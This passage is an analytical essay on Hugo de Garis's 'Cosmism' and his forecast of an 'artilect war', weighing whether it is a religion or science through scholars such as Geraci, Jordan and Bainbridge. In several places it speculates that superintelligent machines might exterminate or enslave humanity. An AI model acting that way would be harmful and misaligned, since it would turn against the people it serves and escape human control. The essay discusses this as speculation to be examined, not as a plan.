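De Garis thinks that Cosmism will help cause the war because it is a religion. His examples of religious wars are the early Islamic conquests, the Crusades, and the wars between Catholics and Protestants. He expects Cosmism to produce "energy and fanaticism" in the same way, as people take out the frustrations of their daily lives on those who oppose their beliefs. He also thinks that if the Terrans killed every Cosmist, the vision would inspire new ones a few decades later, and there might be several wars before the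 Cosmists won.

De Garis does not give the Terrans a comparable religion. Their main emotion is fear, while the Cosmists' is awe. Some Terrans become fanatics who form hate groups and assassinate researchers, but their aim is to stay alive. He mentions priests "in their pulpits" in only one short sentence, which is surprising in a forecast that draws on the Crusades. Jews, Christians and Muslims have long objected strongly to worshipping things that people have made, and some of them would surely oppose artilect gods for reasons that have little to do with fear of extermination.

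The religion may not be essential to the forecast. De Garis also expects the AI industry to become the world's largest and the American and Chinese armed forces to compete for smarter weapons. These pressures could keep the work going without any believers. In the book, a series of accidents leads to a worldwide ban. Several hundred Cosmists then move to an asteroid, perhaps disguised as a religious order that mines for a living, and develop a secret weapon in case people on Earth find out. In the 2008 version, the Terrans seize a world government and begin a purge, for which the Cosmists have prepared. De Garis calls the details speculation and says he is more confident of the outcome.

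This confidence rests partly on a graph in the 2008 paper. De Garis puts deaths at 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second World War, and extends the curve to "billions" by the end of the twenty-first century. The arithmetic is about right. If deaths kept growing at the same annual percentage rate as between 1815 and 1945, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people, though the upper figure is more than the number of people likely to be alive.

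Three wars are a poor basis for a trend, however. The Taiping civil war in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s, would not fit the curve, and there has been no war on the scale of the last of the three for more than eighty years. The graph is also a guess at how many people any great war would kill by then, and it gives no evidence about whether a war over artilects will happen.

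Others have found the scenario hard to take seriously. The Transhumanism wiki's entry on de Garis, on Fandom, quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who called such predictions "entertaining science fiction horror stories". In 2009, J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, debated de Garis at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. The *Conference Schedule* lists the debate as "Artilect War or Utopia?". In the summary in IEET's *Debate on AGI* (2009), Hall argues that rising machine intelligence will create a utopia for humanity, while de Garis argues that it will lead to the worst war in history.

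The two positions are partly compatible, since Hall is mainly concerned with how the machines will benefit people and de Garis with the war people will fight before the machines are built. De Garis grants in the book that artilects might turn out to be harmless and simply leave the planet. But he thinks the Terrans could never be sure of this in advance, so the war might happen even if the machines were going to bring utopia. To answer him, an optimist has to show that the machines will be good for people and that enough people will believe this in time to prevent the war.

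The war also depends on slow progress, as one of his readers pointed out. If machines went from the first signs of real intelligence to far beyond the human level in a few years, nobody would have time to form armies. De Garis calls this period the "climbing time" and agrees that if it lasted less than about five years, there would be no artilect war, though human beings might then face the artilects themselves. He expected it to last at least ten years, and probably much longer, because he thought engineers would have to figure out how the brain works piece by piece.

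### The audience votes

De Garis's other evidence for a bitter conflict is a vote he holds at the end of his talks. He asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. In the book, he says he first expected about one in ten to vote for building them. The results were usually around half and half, ranging from 40 to 60 per cent on either side. He takes this to mean that the issue will split humanity down the middle.

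The votes show that many people can be brought to say yes, at least in a lecture hall, but they are weak evidence of what people in general think. The voters had chosen to attend a talk about artificial brains, had just heard an enthusiast describe them, and faced no consequences for saying yes. The question also doesn't specify how large the risk is. Two people with the same values could give opposite answers if one imagined a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and the other imagined an even chance.

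De Garis does not rely on the votes consistently either. Elsewhere in the book he predicts that most people will side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove", because fear is so strong. In the 2008 paper, he says that most of his listeners are, like him, "highly ambivalent". It is not obvious that people who can see both sides would fight a war over the question.

### De Garis's own division

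De Garis himself is the best example of this ambivalence. He writes that he is "publicly" Terran and "privately" Cosmist. He would be proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but horrified to be remembered as the "father of gigadeath". His second wife's mother died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he says he has had to live with the effects of genocide for years.

A critic in an online newsletter mocked de Garis for warning the world about robots that he was inventing. De Garis says he often hears this charge, and his reply is one of the longest in the book. He argues that research would go on without him, that artificial brains would be useful and harmless for decades, and that the people who build them are the first to see the danger and so have a duty to speak. These are fair reasons to give a warning but weaker reasons to continue the work, since anyone who contributes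 to a dangerous project can say that others would do it anyway.

Then he asks himself whether he would continue if he were certain that billions of people would die as a result. His "cold Cosmist side" would push ahead, because humanity is insignificant on the scale of the universe. His human side finds the idea "totally repulsive". He does not choose between them, and says he will have to learn to live with the dilemma. He was still torn in his June 2026 interview, a quarter of a century later.

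Even in public, de Garis is not quite a Terran by his own definition. A Terran wants humanity never to build artilects, while de Garis wants people to be able to stop the Cosmists if the majority chooses to. He has also told his readers that, deep down, he hopes humanity will build artilects.

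## Whether Cosmism is a religion, and whether it is scientific

A critic who calls Cosmism "pseudo-religious" could mean that it lacks what real religions have, that it is a religion falsely presented as science, or that it is a dangerous religion. These complaints are hard to reconcile. If Cosmism is only a political programme in grand language, for example, it can hardly also be a dangerous faith. Scholars of religion have mostly written about a wider group of authors that includes de Garis, so what they say about the group may not be true of him.

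### De Garis and the apocalyptic pattern

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci traces the hopes in popular books on AI back to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, evil forces make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those forces, as he always planned, and set up a perfect kingdom where the saved live forever in glorified, angelic bodies. Geraci calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI" and finds it mainly in Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who put technological evolution in God's place.

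Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, reduce the pattern to four parts. Writers who fit it divide the world into mind and body, with machines on the side of mind. They feel alienated from their bodies because brains learn slowly and then die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation, and they expect people to enter it by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines. Geraci and Robinson also find a counterpart to the thousand-year reign of Jesus in the belief that machines will create a paradise on earth before they replace biological life.

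De Garis is a minor figure in both accounts. Geraci lists him among the writers who support Moravec and Kurzweil, and cites his despair at the limits of flesh and his hope for robotic gods. Geraci also notes de Garis's suggestion that the laws of physics may themselves lead to supremely intelligent machines.

Cosmism fits much of the pattern. De Garis complains that people die too soon and that their brains miss most of the universe, and his artilects would leave for a larger world. He also forecasts a terrible final war. But nobody in his story is saved, except perhaps the Cyborgs. His Cosmists build a successor and then die. The story also lacks justice, since the artilects might exterminate their builders along with the people who tried to stop them.

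Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012) runs into the same difficulty. She correctly names de Garis among the engineers who expect machines to supersede their designers. But she finds the religious side of transhumanism, the movement for overcoming human limits through technology, mainly in its hope of "cyber-immortality", and de Garis wants to be superseded without being immortal. His religious feeling is awe for something greater than himself. The closer biblical parallel may be the Book of Job, in which God answers a suffering man's complaints by pointing out how vast creation is and how little the man understands of it.

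Geraci's comparison with Japan suggests that machines can have a place in religion without any apocalypse. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their early robots, and in 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate the emperor's accession. None of these machines had to be smarter than people. De Garis built artificial brains near Kyoto for most of the 1990s, yet his gods are of the Western kind, far superior to people and might soon move far away from them. This somewhat supports Geraci's view that a religious background shapes what people expect of robots, though de Garis is only one case.

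### Nine features of a religion

Gregory Jordan's *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion* (2006) compares transhumanism with the scholar Alles's list of nine features of typical religions. Jordan thinks transhumanism looks little like a typical religion at first sight. Cosmism fits the list only slightly better.

| Feature | Cosmism |
|---|---|
| Gods | Forecasts them |
| Sacred objects | Forecasts one, the artilect |
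| Ritual | Lacks it |
| Moral code with the gods' approval | Lacks it |
| Religious feelings | Has them |
| Prayer | Lacks it |
| World view | Has one |
| Organisation of a person's whole life | Forecasts it |
| Social group | Forecasts it |

Cosmism most resembles a religion in the feelings it involves. Jordan mentions the theologian Rudolf Otto, who described religious experience as fear and fascination in the face of something "wholly Other". A machine that nobody could understand and that might kill everyone fits this description very well, and de Garis's division between his Terran and Cosmist sides is close to one between fear and fascination. Cosmism also clearly has a world view, since de Garis has a picture of the universe and of how little an individual matters in it.

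The entry on gods could be more generous. Jordan suggests that a being might count as "supernatural" if it had the greatest powers that nature allows. A Cosmist who shares de Garis's belief in alien artilects also believes in gods that already exist. Prayer would make little sense, however, if artilects thought as little of people as people think of mice. The closest thing to a ritual is the evening with the galaxy viewer that de Garis imagines.

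Cosmism's one great duty is to build artilects. It gives no guidance on telling the truth or looking after the sick, and it has no god yet who could approve a rule. Such matters make up much of what most religions teach.

There is little evidence of a social group of Cosmists. The 1999 mailing-list post *Artilects & stuff* noted that people could "apparently" join a "Cosmists Team", but gave no sign that anyone had. The votes at de Garis's talks measure opinion, not membership. Jordan names seven small religions that had grown up around transhumanism by 2006, including the Church of Virus and the Society for Universal Immortalism. De Garis's Cosmism is not among them, although his book had been online for about five years by then. De Garis seems to have been the religion's only known member, and he described himself in public as a Terran.

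So Cosmism clearly has two of the nine features. Jordan points out that a religion need not have all of them and that nobody knows how many are enough, so a lot depends on the definition. In Jordan's summary, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz saw religion as whatever joins a view of the world to a way of life. Cosmism fits this description, since de Garis draws conclusions from the size of the universe about what people should do with their lives, but communism would fit it as well.

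Geraci prefers David Chidester's definition of religion as a way of working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. De Garis's book fits this definition closely, since it places artilects above humans and bacteria below them. Chidester also describes the "authentic fake", a fraudulent set of practices that still has real religious effects, such as giving people a sense of transcendence and bringing them together. Geraci applies the phrase to Apocalyptic AI. It suits Cosmism less well, because de Garis offers few practices and openly tells his readers that he thought of the religion himself. Jordan would count this openness in Cosmism's favour, as he thinks a transhumanist religion should boast that people designed it.

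Cosmism's lack of a congregation matters less under the definition of religion that Horváth and Lovász (2026) use in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*. It comes from the psychologist William James, who defined religion by what individuals feel and do, in solitude, in relation to whatever they consider divine. James thought that mystical experiences are hard to put into words, soon pass, seem to reveal a truth, and come over a person from outside. De Garis's "space consciousness" has at least the last two of these features, since it overwhelms him and seems to show him how small human affairs are, though he has less trouble putting it into words.

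Scholars still disagree about whether transhumanism as a whole is a religion. In Horváth and Lovász's account, Tirosh-Samuelson considers it a secular faith and even a new religious movement, while Boris Rähme calls it an ideology because most of it involves nothing supernatural. Horváth and Lovász complain that neither has paid enough attention to what transhumanists experience. They cite a Mormon transhumanist who, after complications in childbirth, felt grateful and even affectionate towards the hospital machines. They conclude that transhumanism can function as a religion when it produces such experiences, and they want researchers to collect more accounts of them.

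The only good testimony about Cosmism comes from de Garis. Under James's definition, his own feelings may be enough to show that he has a religion, but they would not show that Cosmism is a religion for anyone else.

### Religion posing as science

Geraci thinks that many commentators miss the "intellectual honesty" with which writers such as Kurzweil and de Garis make their spiritual claims. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest", and Geraci cites de Garis beside him as someone who sees the need for a new religion. It is hard to accuse de Garis of hiding a religion inside his science, because he lists "scientific religion" as one of his main arguments. Horváth and Lovász read Tirosh-Samuelson as saying that transhumanism is a religion unaware of being one. That may be a fair criticism of transhumanism in general, but it does not apply to de Garis.

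But de Garis's honesty about the religion does not make his forecasts scientifically sound. Geraci says that writers like him use old themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. De Garis mostly does the reverse, using the authority of physics to make his gods believable. The important accusation is therefore that his forecasts are bad science, and several scientists have said this about similar forecasts.

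Chris Malcolm, the bluntest critic, called such predictions horror stories. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) sets out to explain why it is "silly" to think that robots or other superintelligent machines will replace people as the dominant form of life. He is surprised that so many well-educated people take the idea seriously. He argues against a machine takeover and does not discuss whether anyone should worship machines. If he is right, the Terrans have much less to fear, but a war between humans could still happen, because people have fought over mistaken fears before. The religion could survive too, because a machine might be far wiser than any person without ruling the world.

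Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, was cast as an opponent of de Garis, but he took the forecast seriously. The 2006 version of Wikipedia's entry on de Garis refers to a web page about a meeting in Zurich in March 2000. Its title, presumably a joke, describes de Garis, a Cosmist, as having fired the first shot in the artilect war at Warwick, a Terran. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, Warwick expected machines to become more intelligent than people and enslave them, because humans had used their own intelligence to dominate other species. He thought the only hope was for people to turn themselves into cyborgs, which would make him a Cyborg rather than a Terran in de Garis's scheme. Geraci counts him as an Apocalyptic AI author.

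In Times Higher Education's *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, the committee of Britain's oldest AI society objected to Warwick giving the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, which are for children. It compared the story of robot masters to *War of the Worlds* and *Terminator*, and called people who made such claims "computologers", apparently to suggest astrologers. This is a plain accusation of pseudoscience that would also cover de Garis's artilects. But the committee said that everyone is entitled to their beliefs. Like Malcolm, it objected to the forecast but did not criticize the religion.

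The dismissals were easier to defend when they appeared. Geraci describes a 2008 special report in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, in which most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain but thought this was centuries away at the earliest. AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. This makes it harder to dismiss the idea of superintelligent machines as silly, but de Garis's claims about a factor of a trillion trillion still need separate evidence.

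### Gods that people make

Tirosh-Samuelson has a theological objection that would stand even if the forecasts came true. Horváth and Lovász quote a later essay in which she accuses transhumanists of trying to engineer transcendence while forgetting that "the truly Transcendent is in principle unknowable". An artilect the size of an asteroid would still be an object in the universe, with parts that could fail. People might understand it no better than mice understand people, but another artilect might understand it fully. Neither people nor artilects could understand the God that Tirosh-Samuelson has in mind.

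De Garis could answer that he never promised a god of that kind. He wants a physical being that humans can build and that is great enough to admire. But then "god" means only a very powerful creature, which weakens his charge of deicide, since the horror of "deicide" comes mostly from the older meaning of "god".

Some believers are happy to take part in creation, so the objection is not simply that people should leave it to God. In *Knocking on Heaven's door*, Giulio Prisco notes that one of Nikolai Fyodorov's favourite Bible passages was the promise that believers will do greater works than Jesus did. Critics say that taking control of evolution is against God's will, and Prisco replies that it may be exactly what God wants. Mormon transhumanists likewise see themselves as creating worlds together with God. These believers accept a great deal of technology, but they already have a God and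 want to use technology to save people, and neither is true of de Garis's Cosmists.

### Dangerous religions and useful ones

Geraci reports that several critics think this kind of religiosity is dangerous, because it teaches believers to care less about human bodies and lives and distracts them from present problems. Kurzweil's followers can reply that technology will solve those problems, but de Garis cannot, since his artilects might have no interest in helping anyone. His imagined Cosmist leader, who would trade a billion lives for one artilect, is a clear example of the disregard for human life that worries the critics. James thought people should judge a religious experience by its fruits, and de Garis himself forecasts that the fruits of Cosmism will include the worst war in history.

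Jordan defends new religions against the general charge that religion causes wars. He suspects that such wars are really about the identity of communities, with religion serving mainly as a label. This defence does little to help Cosmism, because the Terrans would be fighting to stay alive and would object to the machines whatever the Cosmists called them. But it does suggest that most of the danger comes from building the machines. Religion would add to the danger by making Cosmists harder to bargain with, though there are hardly any Cosmists so far. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one book of Apocalyptic AI, but Moravec and Kurzweil were by far the most popular authors.

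The social scientist William Sims Bainbridge, in *Religion for a Galactic Civilization 2.0*, thinks that humanity needs a religion of this demanding sort. His argument starts with how long it would take to colonize the galaxy. If colony ships travel at a thousandth of the speed of light between worlds 25 light years apart, and each colony needs a thousand years before it can send out more, each step takes about 26,000 years. Some 4,000 steps would cross the galaxy, so a single species could colonize all of it in roughly a hundred million years, which is far less than the age of life on earth. Since no species seems to have done so, Bainbridge suspects that civilizations usually either settle into a safe and static existence or destroy themselves.

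Bainbridge thinks that ordinary motives are too weak to get a species to the stars before one of these things happens. He thinks only a movement with transcendent goals could get it there, and he calls such a movement's success "a kind of lucky insanity". He also says that a species that keeps allowing radical movements will eventually blow itself up. De Garis also values religion for its energy and expects that energy to help cause a disaster, but Bainbridge hopes that expansion into space will come first and make the species harder to destroy.

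Bainbridge's imagined religion, the "Cosmic Order", also has much of what Cosmism lacks, including something for members to do, a moral rule and a strong reason to join. Members would record their memories and personalities, write autobiographies, and preserve their DNA, so that later generations could rebuild them as colonists on distant planets. They would have to earn each new life by helping to settle space. Bainbridge believes that only a victory over death could persuade people to make the enormous investment this requires. If he is right, Cosmism was never likely to attract many people, because de Garis offers his followers only the chance to make something that will outlive them. Bainbridge also got a little further than de Garis with organising, as a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that aims at mind uploading.

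However, his argument is about what a religion could achieve, and a false religion might get people to the stars just as well as a true one. De Garis set a stricter standard when he asked for a religion that scientists could believe.

Prisco and Ben Goertzel borrowed the name "cosmism" in 2010 for a much friendlier outlook. In *What Is Cosmism?*, part of the online edition of *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel argues that today's standard world views and values will be very poor guides through the coming changes, so he too wants something that can serve some of the purposes of religion. Prisco's chapter reprints the book's "Ten Cosmist Convictions", which include sentient AI, mind uploading, settlement of the stars, and a future science that fulfils most of the promises of religion. But some people will remain human, with far more choices than they have now, and the new ethics will be based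 on spreading joy, growth and freedom. Prisco explains that "will" in these statements expresses intention, not inevitability.

Prisco's version does include godlike beings, because he thinks that anyone able to resurrect the dead would be practically indistinguishable from God. They matter to him because they could bring back everyone who ever lived. Someone could share all of de Garis's awe at the universe, and his need for a religion without superstition, and become this kind of Cosmist without ever agreeing to risk humanity for an artilect. But Prisco's version relies on more speculative science than de Garis's. An artilect needs no new laws of physics, whereas Prisco's resurrection may depend on science thousands of years away, and he expects future scientists to find his own theories of it naive.
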